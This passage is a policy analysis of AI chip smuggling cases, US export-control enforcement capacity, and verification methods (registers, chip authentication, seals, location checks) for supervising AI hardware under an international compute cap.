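Malaysian customs officers also seized 30 AI servers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport on October 15, 2026. The servers were worth about $12.2 million, and the shipper had declared them as electric components. They were in transit between two Asian countries without a Malaysian permit, according to the Associated Press's *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). Officials haven't named either country or the type of chip. They suspect the syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including one on June 5, when officers found 72 servers in the airport's free-trade zone.

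If the suspicion is right, the group tried again four months after losing 72 servers. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* puts the June shipment at about $13 million and the total for at least five cases at more than $25 million. The two known seizures account for that much, so the other cases must have involved little hardware or none. Officials haven't described those cases, which may have been small lots.

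Malaysia's July 2025 permit requirement helped make these seizures possible by making transit without a permit an offense in itself. Customs officers now need only establish what is in the box, whereas in earlier cases they would have had to rely on the false description of the goods.

Authorities did not recover chips from China in any of the cases described so far, so only interception kept the hardware from buyers in these cases. A compute cap with China as a party might allow recovery, since Chinese officials could then seize undeclared chips.

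### How long discovery took

In the earlier table, the delay from first shipment to charges or a plea ranges from about eight months to two years and nine months. Authorities usually learn of a scheme sooner. They received the tip about the New Jersey warehouse 59 days after the first suspicious "adapter" filing, and seized Hao Global's boards in Atlanta about three months after its first shipment left North Carolina.

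Those two are the fastest, and both led to chips that were still in the United States. In the Super Micro case, ten months passed between the largest known shipments and the indictment. The rack in Shanghai came to light about a year after Gigabyte delivered it to Malaysia. Epoch mentions a long gap between a hold on shipments to Company-1 and the charges. It attributes the hold to the Bureau of Industry and Security, while the published summary of the indictment attributes it to Super Micro's own compliance staff. If Epoch is right, officials had doubts while the servers were still being shipped.

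Under a cap like the draft treaty's, even the fastest of these discoveries could come too late. Hao Global's first 60 baseboards left in November 2024. If they were installed in China soon afterward, they could have finished a prohibited run by the time agents seized the next batch in February. Epoch's definition of detection includes diversions that authorities learn about after a year, when the computation would be long over.

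### Inspectors, checks and budgets

Export control officers, who work from US embassies and consulates and visit foreign buyers, are the officials best placed to find a diverted server abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had 12 of them in June 2025, when its head asked Congress for 30 (Axios, 2025). By July 2026 it had 25. Kessler (2026), the under secretary in charge of BIS, requests 65 in his testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget*.

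Kessler also asked Congress to raise the enforcement unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million and its staff from 299 to 669 positions. The request for the whole bureau is $450 million, according to Mondaq. That would pay for 1,077 positions, including 290 more enforcement agents, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm. Congress often grants less than requested. For fiscal year 2026, the request was $313 million and the bureau's budget was $235 million.

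CNAS calculated that three reported smuggling cases had probably made about $140 million in profit, while it put the export enforcement budget at $55 million a year. The budget is now $122 million, still less than the estimated profit from those three cases.

The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Officers stationed abroad made about 88% of them. With 12 officers, that would be roughly 135 checks each, or more than two a week. The checks covered every kind of controlled product, from aircraft parts to laboratory equipment, as did the year's 705 detentions and 232 seizures. The summary has no separate figures for AI chips.

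Agents in the United States are also overloaded. Each handled an average of 26 cases and 19 leads, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). The bureau used both that document and Kessler's testimony to argue for more money, so it had reason to stress the shortage. But the department's inspector general, who had no such interest, also found serious weaknesses.

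The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) covers post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong. In fiscal year 2024, officials selected 174 of nearly 1.8 million exports for a check, or about one in 10,000. Of the 642 checks approved over five years, 99 remained open in the bureau's case system. Officers had never carried out 23 of these, and half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. Because of the delays, staff had not opened investigative leads on five checks or put 13 sets of Chinese parties on an internal watch list. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors because the software can't flag overdue checks.

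These were checks on declared exports to China, not on servers supposedly bound for Thailand or Malaysia, so the numbers don't measure how often smuggled chips are detected. They do show that a shipment selected for a check could go unvisited for years without anyone in charge noticing. A separate May 2026 audit by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, on controls against Russia and Belarus, found weaknesses in how the bureau picks high-risk shipments. The bureau agreed to both recommendations in the China audit and four of six in the other. In July, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter to the bureau that cites press reports of dysfunction and low morale there.

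The procedure for end-use checks limits what they can find. Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks* explains that the foreign company first hears from the embassy, or in some countries from its own government, in a letter that identifies the transactions in question. A dishonest buyer therefore learns which servers it needs to show the officer. Because the letter ties the check to particular purchases, an officer who confirms that one order of eight servers is in place learns nothing about the buyer's other orders.

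The November 2026 license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries should alert the Bureau of Industry and Security to more buyers before they receive any chips. The bureau could already inspect unlicensed sales after delivery, but a license application lets it visit the buyer first. Only 54 of the 1,840 checks in fiscal year 2025 took place before shipment, so visiting even a modest share of the new applicants would greatly increase the number of pre-shipment checks. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the bureau also threatens new restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion.

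## Serial numbers, seals and location checks as safeguards against small removals

Between visits to a supervised site, inspectors could use seals, cameras and remote checks of each chip's location. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list site inspections and automatic location tracking among ten ways to verify compliance. They caution that nobody yet knows how well some of the hardware-based methods work in practice, and suggest combining methods so that each covers the others' weaknesses.

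### A register with an entry for every chip

Baker describes a register much like the draft treaty's, using methods from nuclear arms control, though he offers it as an illustration, not a policy proposal. It would cover every cutting-edge AI chip in a country and the machines that make them. Owners could keep data-center chips only in factories, data centers, storage facilities and plants that destroy them, or in transit between these places for a limited time. Inspectors would check entries at random, as in Shavit's proposal.

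Random checks are much better at revealing accumulated losses than the theft of a single server. In the earlier example, a sample of 912 servers had a 95% chance of including at least one of the 41 missing machines. To have the same chance of noticing one missing server, inspectors would have to check 11,875 of the 12,500.

An operator who can't show inspectors a chip might claim that it left for another site the day before. Baker proposes a minimum stay for chips at each site, so that inspectors can always see most of the stock. The draft treaty's requirement of 14 days' notice before any move would also help. Without such rules, an operator with 100 sites could name many more plausible destinations than an operator with one.

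No government is known to keep a register like this for AI chips. Manufacturers already have parts of such a register, and a public warranty database was enough to link the rack in Shanghai to Gigabyte.

### Reading a label and testing a built-in key

Smugglers can swap serial-number stickers, as brokers allegedly did in the Super Micro case. Electronic authentication is much harder to fake. The manufacturer stores a secret key in each chip and issues a matching certificate. An inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against the certificate. The number is new each time, so replaying an earlier reply doesn't work. A dummy can't produce a valid signature, and if an older chip has replaced a newer one, its signature won't match the newer chip's certificate.

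This method would also reveal a baseboard missing from a chassis that still looks intact.

Nvidia's customers can already authenticate their chips through the company's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence. Each chip signs measurements of its own configuration, according to an Nvidia technical post. An Nvidia server then compares them with reference values and returns a pass or a fail, daily or on demand. The service authenticates only Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. That limit comes from the service, since Intel lists the H100 among the chips its own authentication service can verify. Neither company lists the A100, the model in both shipments that Janford Realtor allegedly got to China.

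A signature proves that a particular chip exists and is running, but not that it is in the room. An operator could forward the inspector's random number over the internet to a chip in another country and return its reply. Inspectors could prevent this by disconnecting the building from outside networks during the test, or by plugging their own equipment directly into the server. A broken chip can't sign anything, so a thief could still leave a dead chip in place of a stolen one and claim it was the original.

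Authentication also requires trust in whoever issues the certificates. Under an agreement between the United States and China, Chinese officials might worry that an American manufacturer could certify chips that don't exist to conceal American diversion. Inspectors could reduce that risk by recording each chip's certificate when they first examine it in person and accepting no other certificate for that chip later. This would not help if the manufacturer had kept copies of the chips' secret keys.

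### Seals and cameras

Nuclear inspectors close containers with tamper-evident seals, which show whether they have been opened, and leave cameras running between visits. In a data center, a seal across a server's lid and mounting bolts would reveal the removal of one baseboard, or even one chip. Inspectors would find out only at their next visit unless the seal was electronic and reported its own opening.

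Legitimate repairs would break many seals. At the failure rate used earlier, the 100,000 chips in the example have about 100 failures a week. If one in ten requires a technician to open the server, inspectors would have to replace about ten seals a week, usually at ten different sites in the dispersed version. Seals are therefore better suited to equipment that nobody needs to open, such as spares, servers in storage and loads on trucks. Customers are also least likely to notice when this equipment goes missing.

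Baker suggests cameras at data centers, in storage facilities and along transport routes. A camera over a loading door would record a 130-kilogram server leaving the building, and inspectors could compare the footage with the repair log. The camera could easily miss a single chip in someone's bag. Cameras inside the server hall would cover more but would also show inspectors the layout of a company's equipment, which some operators would want to keep private.

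There is no public account of inspectors sealing or filming AI servers to verify an agreement. The closest example is surveillance footage of the alleged relabeling in the Super Micro case.

The nuclear record is encouraging about large removals. Baker found no sign that any state had tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards, its standard inspection regime. Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to do so but never carried out their plans. Safeguards may have deterred states from diverting material, or states may have preferred to use secret facilities.

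The record for small removals is less reassuring. Baker notes a few reported cases, including in Yugoslavia and South Korea, in which someone diverted tiny amounts of nuclear material from facilities under these safeguards. The amounts were far below what the safeguards are designed to detect and didn't matter much for making a bomb. The margin would be much narrower under a compute cap of 10^24 operations, because three stolen servers would be about a fourteenth of the 41 needed for a prohibited run.

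### Repairs, returns and scrapped chips

Inspectors could ask an operator to authenticate a server before it leaves for repair. If every chip signs correctly and completes a short test, the server probably doesn't need to leave the site.

Fault records could help inspectors choose which repairs to question. Nvidia's monitoring software collects warning signs such as memory errors and faults in the links between chips. A server with no warning signs before its supposed breakdown would deserve a closer look, although some parts do fail without warning. An operator could also fake the faults, since he controls the machine that runs the software.

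The repair company would release a replacement only after receiving the old part. Manufacturers often handle warranty returns similarly to avoid giving away free parts. One-for-one exchange keeps the number of chips at each site constant, so a technician can't create an unexplained gap by exaggerating failures. The repair company would need to examine the returned chip, not just its label, because a thief could put a stolen chip's label on a different broken one.

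Scrapped chips need similar treatment. Baker proposes that inspectors watch their destruction with the help of unattended cameras, or that the chips be stored until they are unusable or obsolete. Storage would work poorly under a strict cap, because chips become obsolete mainly when better ones replace them, and an agreement might slow or stop that. If algorithms kept improving, a stored H100 would also become more useful for AI each year.

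A hundred sites could send their broken servers to one repair center, where inspectors could be present all the time. Someone would still have to check each server before it left its site.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond. If a server sends a chip a random number and gets the signed reply 10 milliseconds later, the signal can have covered at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip must be within 1,000 km of the server. Network equipment and the time the chip takes to sign can only slow the reply, so a slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away.

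The method works well for some smuggling routes. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a server in Singapore would wait at least 38 milliseconds for a reply from Shanghai. A chip in the neighboring Malaysian state of Johor could reply in a few milliseconds. The method works less well close to China. Hanoi is roughly 130 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within 1.3 milliseconds to rule out a location in China, and ordinary network delays could use up most of that time. Querying the chip from several servers can narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

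Even then, the check only narrows a chip's location to a region. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A circle of that radius around a data center in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, would include much of Singapore.

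An operator can't make a distant chip seem close by relaying messages through a computer at the declared site, because the computer still has to wait for the distant chip's signature. To avoid that wait, the operator would have to copy the secret key out of the chip. Relaying does work over short distances. If the operator moved servers to a hidden room 10 km away and ran a fiber back to the declared site, the extra delay would be only 0.1 milliseconds. The servers would pass both the authentication and the delay check, and only a visit would reveal that they had moved.

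A chip that is switched off doesn't reply to a location check, so a stolen server looks the same as one with a failed power supply. Following up on servers that don't reply can still reveal a theft. Under the earlier assumptions, about 20 of the 12,500 servers would be away for repair at any time. If a thief took 41 in one night, the next daily check would find about 61 servers not replying instead of 20. A quarterly count could leave the same loss unnoticed for 90 days.

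If a thief took two or three servers a week and reported them as out for repair, the daily total of responding servers would hardly change. Inspectors would therefore have to follow up on each server that missed its return date. Spares that are normally switched off would not respond even if they were still on site, so operators would have to turn them on for scheduled checks.

### Nvidia's location software

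Fleet Intelligence also provides the first commercial version of this location check. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had developed software that could estimate which country a chip was in. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, the software uses network delay rather than GPS. Customers install it themselves, and it measures how long messages take to travel to and from Nvidia's servers. TechInformed reports that Nvidia planned to offer the feature first on Blackwell chips, which have stronger security than earlier generations. The software was optional at first, and Nvidia told Wccftech that it had no kill switch to disable chips remotely.

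Nvidia has since made the software harder to decline. In early November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enroll if they wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to scarce chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software. On November 30, Nvidia announced a broader compliance program that will require all neoclouds outside the United States to use the software so that they can verify their products' identity and location in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. The company will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*.

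The software covers more than 100,000 chips, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone reportedly imported and about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's count. Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement will start or how auditors will check locations, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It also hasn't disclosed any penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

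Enrollment could matter more than location. The servers in the Super Micro case allegedly never reached a data center, so nobody would have installed the software on them. If Nvidia had given buyers a deadline to enroll each chip and compared enrollments with sales, Company-1 would have had thousands of overdue servers within months. A buyer could ask for more time because its building wasn't ready, but would have to explain the delay for specific serial numbers. Nvidia has not announced such a deadline.

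Privacy is one objection to requiring the software. The software reports how busy each chip is and how much power it draws, which could reveal when a company is training a large model, and foreign operators would be sending this information to an American company. Nvidia says the software collects only data about the machine, can't change the machine's settings and has public source code that customers can inspect. These protections help customers worried about spying, but they do less for inspectors, because an operator who runs the software on his own server can also shut it down.

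Nvidia provides the software free, so the main burden appears to be delay. For *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) interviewed an executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, who worried that customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance. But his company would adopt the software if that helped its customers get approval for chips.

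Nvidia has strongly opposed building trackers into its hardware. "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products," the company said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. A hardware tracker would be harder for an operator to disable than one in software, but a flaw in it could affect every customer and might be difficult to fix after delivery.

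### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require some form of tracking for exported chips. In early December 2026 it was close to passing but not yet law. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. On December 3, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to include it in the annual defense bill, according to people familiar with the talks. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, notes that Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century. The final text wasn't yet public.

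The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The rule would therefore seem not to cover chips that are already abroad and stay where they are, whereas a compute cap would have to cover chips already installed.

The bill wouldn't necessarily require any signal from the chip, though it is commonly described as a tracking law. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and location signals as the three options. An attestation would add little against a buyer like Company-1, which allegedly supplied false documents routinely. The committee's version also lets the Commerce Department accept companies' existing security practices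 and waive some requirements if they would harm US competitiveness, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

Supporters of the Chip Security Act argue that China's AI industry depends heavily on American technology and illicit purchases. They also point to a provision that would require chip makers to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. That provision could help with small lots, since a manufacturer may receive a warranty claim from the wrong country long before an official visits the site.

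The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him that the company could implement them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Nvidia's decision to require its own software outside the United States weakens the case that country-level location checks are infeasible, but it doesn't show that they are reliable against an operator who wants to defeat them.

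Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticizes the inspection option because the committee's text calls for "periodic" audits without requiring that they be random or unannounced. She says she has no legal expertise, but the brokers who allegedly prepared a warehouse the day before an inspection illustrate her point. Under the IAEA's strongest agreements, inspectors can enter a declared nuclear site on two hours' notice, down from 24 hours under older ones. Two hours would be enough to hide a few machines, but probably not to set up thousands of dummies.

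### What each additional site would need

The safeguards differ in how much of the work inspectors can do from one place.

| Safeguard | Needed once for many sites | Needed at every site |
|---|---|---|
| Register with random checks | One list and one random draw | A visit whenever the draw selects a machine there |
| Authentication by built-in key | A record of certificates and a server to send queries | Chips that are switched on and connected, or an inspector with test equipment |
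| Delay-based location check | A few querying servers in each region | A network connection |
| Seals | A record of seal numbers | Seals, and someone to replace them after repairs |
| Cameras | Staff or software to review footage | A camera at each exit |
| Control of repairs | Inspectors at a shared repair center | A test of each server before it leaves |

Remote authentication and delay checks work about equally well at any number of sites. They could check all 12,500 servers every day, whether the servers are in one building or a hundred. One querying server can handle every site within a few hundred kilometers, so sites spread over a dozen countries would need more querying servers than a hundred sites in one country.

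The need for seals and cameras depends much more on the number of sites. If the large site has ten exits and each of 100 small sites has two, the dispersed version needs 200 exit cameras instead of ten. A diverter could look for a site with an unreliable camera or a missing seal. The extra equipment is partly offset by the short time inspectors need to count everything at a small site, which is about four hours. If they came often and without warning, they could do without some of the permanent equipment that a large hall needs.

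Remote checks would also reveal if a government stopped cooperating. If it disconnected its sites, all the chips would stop responding at once, and the other parties would know within a day, however many sites the country had. They would still need inspectors or satellites to find out where the servers went next.

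## How far smuggling cases apply to supervised sites under a compute cap

Chip smuggling can support opposite conclusions about a compute cap. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes a chip agreement inspired by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, argues that export controls already create the incentives to evade such an agreement, yet diversion has been "relatively small and insignificant." Epoch AI's later estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents undercuts the claim that diversion has been small. A pessimist can now argue that because smugglers moved hundreds of thousands of chips past sellers and officials, thieves could also take chips from supervised sites, and that more sites would mean more thefts.

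There is good evidence for the pessimist's starting point, though the total is an estimate. Whether the same smuggling methods would work on installed and registered machines depends on how similar the conditions are. No known case allows a comparison between a company with one site and a similar company with many, so the claim that more sites would leak more chips rests on reasoning about doors, staff and deliveries rather than on observed losses.

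### What a cap would take away from smugglers

Smugglers have mostly obtained chips by ordering them, and Epoch AI notes that every known diversion case went through middlemen. A cap could close much of that route. Under the draft treaty, the technical body would track each new chip from the factory until its installation in a declared cluster, and nobody could sell a chip without authorization. A factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. A shell buyer like Company-1 would have to install its servers where inspectors could see them before sending them elsewhere.

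Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, expects new chips to be considerably easier to track than chips already sold, because a few plants make nearly all new chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even the low figure is about 300 times the 325 chips that could complete a prohibited run in 90 days, and a buyer could get that many without facing inspection. Stealing from a supervised site would make sense only if it were easier than buying from that stock.

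Sellers also had a reason to ship, and insiders at Super Micro allegedly got compliance holds lifted. An international inspectorate would have no sales to protect, but the companies running the sites would still have customers to please, and a host government might want to protect its cloud industry.

Inspectors would also check much more often. The earlier plan to sample 912 servers each quarter would cover the equivalent of 29% of the stock in a year, about 3,000 times the rate at which US officials selected exports to China and Hong Kong for post-shipment checks in fiscal year 2024. The draft treaty would at first give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips. Epoch AI's assumption that about a quarter of smuggled chips are discovered therefore can't serve as a detection rate for supervised sites, where detection would depend on the inspection plan.

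### What a cap would make worse

The known smugglers were businesses hiding from governments. Under a cap, the host government could itself divert chips. Scher and Thiergart assess verification methods against this kind of adversary, a well-resourced state. Such a state employs the customs officers and police, and it can order guards to ignore a diversion or refuse an inspector a visa. In the smuggling cases, Malaysian customs officers seized servers and Singaporean police questioned suspects, which would not have happened if those governments had wanted the chips to move.

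Nuclear inspections offer better evidence about governments, and some of it is worrying. According to Baker, Iraq planned to take uranium from a safeguarded reactor after the backlash to its invasion of Kuwait, but canceled the plan because allied bombing had accidentally destroyed other equipment it needed. The safeguards may have had little to do with that decision.

Baker also looked at how the IAEA came to investigate secret nuclear facilities in four countries. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it had exceptional powers from the UN Security Council after the Gulf War. If a government moved servers to a hidden building, other countries' spies and satellites might matter more than the number of declared sites. Dispersal could make detection slightly easier, because a government that took servers from many sites would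 have to involve more people, any of whom might talk.

A cap would probably also change the reward for diversion. At the resale markup that Epoch AI suggests, the chips in a $250,000 server might sell for $375,000 to $500,000 in China. Under a cap, a chip's lawful value could fall because its owner could no longer use it for large training runs, while a secret project might pay many times the old price. A diverter could use the difference to bribe a site manager. If factories also stopped making chips, lawful chips could become scarce, and owners would have more reason to guard them.

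The biggest difference is that a compute cap can tolerate much less diversion than export controls can. A run that violates a cap of 10^24 operations would need 325 H100s, or about 0.05% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China. Officials enforcing export controls could miss a lot of that size without much effect on the outcome.

Even 325 chips may be too many if the danger comes from running a model instead of training one. Barnett points out that a model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training can run on only a few. The top openly available models need about 1 terabyte of memory, and 16 H100s have 1.28 terabytes, so two stolen servers could probably run one. If someone had already trained a catastrophically dangerous model, Barnett thinks containing it could be prohibitively difficult. The draft treaty doesn't require owners to declare clusters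 of 16 H100s or fewer, so a diverter might not need to steal anything from a supervised site. The choice between large and small sites would then matter little unless the parties also lowered the declaration threshold.

### How dispersal compares at each stage of a chip's life

How far the smuggling cases apply to supervised sites differs between delivery and repair. The table gives the closest known case for each stage, with an assessment of how much it can establish about those sites.

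| Stage | Would more sites add openings? | Closest case | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Yes, more destinations to check | Super Micro, Hao Global | Strong that chips disappear before delivery; none on the number of sites |
| Storage | Yes, more spares in more places | Megaspeed, Company-1's warehouse | Moderate; Megaspeed's chips may not be missing |
| Operation | Yes, but each loss is more visible | Reports of emptied data centers | Weak; unnamed accuser, no quantities |
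| Repair | Yes, more servers leave the building | None | Reasoning only |
| Retirement | Yes, more sales and shipments | Janford Realtor's older chips | Weak; nobody has confirmed they were second-hand |

The 125 servers for a small site weigh about 16 tons, roughly one heavy truckload, so supplying all 12,500 servers would take about 100 loads whether they went to one address or a hundred. Dispersal mainly adds receiving crews, each of which has to recognize a dummy server. It also makes a false address easier to hide. Someone could list a vacant office like Hao Global's as one of 100 small sites, but not as a 100-megawatt data center. An inspector's first visit would expose the office, if it came before the chips were due there.

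**Storage.** Dispersal would probably leave more servers idle, and a thief can take an idle server without interrupting anyone's work. Suppose that 20 of the 12,500 servers are away for repair at any time, as assumed earlier, and that operators want a 99% chance of having a spare for every missing server. One large site would need about 31 spares. A small site would be missing a server only a fifth of the time, but it would still need two spares to reach 99%, or 200 across all 100 sites. A shared depot would reduce that number, but it would add another building to inspect, and every replacement would have to travel from it.

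The Megaspeed case shows how hard it can be for outsiders to account for stored chips, whether or not any of them went to China. The dummy servers allegedly shown to Super Micro's auditors are stronger evidence that stored machines can fool a visitor, because Sun has pleaded guilty to conspiracies in that case. Both companies bought the hardware themselves, so neither case involves an outsider taking spares from an owner who wanted to keep them.

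The objection overlooks an advantage that small sites have during operation. A thief who wants 41 servers, but no more than three from any 125-server site, has to get past the guards at 14 sites. At the large site, one bribed guard could let all 14 vanloads through. Baker also lists hidden rooms inside declared data centers as a possible violation, and a large building has more places for one.

The thief can still choose the 14 worst-run sites out of 100, and the earlier corruption estimates favored consolidation on that point. The smuggling cases can't show which effect is larger. Even in the claim about "ghost" data centers, the operator himself allegedly removed the chips.

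Ordinary theft from small data centers, server rooms and universities would be more relevant evidence than smuggling cases. Police reports, insurance claims and university equipment inventories could provide data on thefts per thousand servers at sites of different sizes. A plain count of burglaries would mislead, because there are probably many more small server rooms than large data centers.

Even a good figure would need adjusting before it could apply to supervised sites, because ordinary server rooms have no inspectors and no international register. Many of these rooms would fall below the draft treaty's threshold, so their chips would be unsupervised from the start. A thief who found two eight-chip H100 servers in each room would have to rob 21 rooms to get 41 servers.

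Consolidation has its clearest advantage at the repair stage. On the earlier assumptions, about ten of the 12,500 servers would need workshop repair each week. A large site could justify its own workshop, with an inspector present, so no server would have to leave the building. A small site would need such a repair only about once every ten weeks, too seldom to keep a technician busy, so its servers would have to travel. Each trip would give someone a plausible reason to load a working machine into a van.

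None of the known cases involves a faked repair. Hao Global's orders show only that there is a market for bare baseboards, which are easier to pass off as spare parts than whole servers. If small sites kept no workshops, visiting technicians could replace boards and take the old ones away. Inspectors would then have to check technicians' vans at 100 sites.

**Retirement.** The draft treaty bans reselling parts from decommissioned hardware without the technical body's approval. Baker warns that an operator could falsely report that chips had been melted. The 100 sites could share one supervised destruction plant, but they would send it more shipments than one large site would for the same number of chips. If the parties stopped making new chips, owners would replace their machines less often, and retirement would matter less.

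### The risk of moving the chips

Dispersal would require moving much of the world's frontier AI hardware at once, and the smuggling cases apply more directly to that move than to anything afterward. Consolidation would leave most of the stock in place because, according to Barnett, the vast majority of AI chips, measured by performance, are already in relatively few large data centers. The draft treaty would mainly relocate clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents.

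Splitting up a site of 12,500 servers would take about 100 truckloads of 125 servers each. If one truck disappeared, the diverter would have enough chips for three prohibited runs at the same time. Company-1 and Hao Global allegedly sent chips to the wrong place themselves rather than losing them to thieves in transit, and an owner or host government could do the same during a large redistribution.

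The register would be least useful during the move. If an inspector drew a serial number and couldn't find the server, the owner might say it was in transit, and that might be true. Scher and colleagues would let inspectors observe transfers, have them accompany all major ones, and allow the technical body to demand records showing who held the chips at each point. But the draft doesn't define a major transfer, so inspectors might never accompany the shipments of an owner who moved three servers at a time. It also lets owners make emergency transfers for safety or security reasons and notify the technical body as soon as practicable.

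The parties could also limit how many servers travel at once. If no more than 40 were in transit, even losing all of them would fall one short of the 41 needed to finish a prohibited run in 90 days. Moving 12,500 servers would take 313 convoys of that size, or more than ten months at one a day. To finish within the draft treaty's 120 days, two or three convoys would have to leave each day, each arriving before the next one left.

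Consolidation would also involve transporting small clusters, which might go unsupervised for some time beforehand. An appendix to the draft treaty describes a slower schedule than the 120 days in its main text. Authorities would locate clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100 and the rest within two years.

Scher and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 10,000 H100s needs 1.2 days to complete 10^24 operations, a cluster of 1,000 needs 11.7 days, and a cluster of 100 needs 117 days. The schedule would therefore reach each cluster shortly before it could finish a prohibited run by itself. Owners could defeat the schedule by pooling clusters, since ten clusters of 100 chips would finish in about 12 days if they worked together efficiently, long before anyone had to find them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a staged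 approach might give states more opportunities to hide chips.

A safer way to disperse chips would be to leave the existing large sites alone and put only newly made chips in small ones, since those have to travel from the factory anyway. This would work only if production continued, and the large sites would still hold most of the chips for years.

### The best case for each arrangement

Advocates of consolidation have reasons beyond theft. Scher and colleagues argue that if other countries could easily disable a government's chips, the prospect of losing them would deter it from breaking the agreement. Barnett adds that widespread proliferation of AI hardware might be effectively irreversible. That warning concerns chips that governments can't locate, but 100 declared sites would all be on the register. If the parties later decided to reverse the dispersal, they would know where the chips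 were, though they would have to transport them again.

Cost could be a more serious objection. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a pause in AI development between two countries, each of which pays to monitor the other for secret advances. In its main example, both countries gain from the agreement until about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about month 32, and doubling it means that the agreement is never worthwhile. If supervising 100 sites doubled the cost of monitoring, dispersal might prevent an agreement even if no servers were diverted. However, the figures come from an illustrative calibration, and the monitoring cost covers every kind of secret advance, so counting servers would probably be a small part of it.

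There is a case for dispersing chips across many small sites. The IAEA already monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, so 100 data centers would not be an unprecedented number to inspect. A small site also limits how many chips any one manager or guard can reach, and makes a loss of a given size easier to notice.

The same limit applies to governments if the sites are in different countries. Under a cap of 10^26 operations, a host government that seized all 100,000 H100s could complete a prohibited run in about a month at 40% utilization. If only a twelfth of the chips were on its territory, the run would take nearly a year. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a country that starts six months behind a paused leader and catches up in 12 months, or in only 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader. Seizing a very large site could move a country toward the shorter time,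 while stealing 41 servers would hardly change how long it takes to catch up.

That protection disappears under a low cap. If the limit is 10^24 operations, a host that seized one small site of 1,000 chips could reach it in about a month. A few dozen stolen servers also matter most under a low cap, so the extra spares, repair trips and deliveries at small sites would be most dangerous there. Dispersal across many countries is easiest to justify under a high cap, when a diverter would need tens of thousands of chips and would take years to collect them in small lots.
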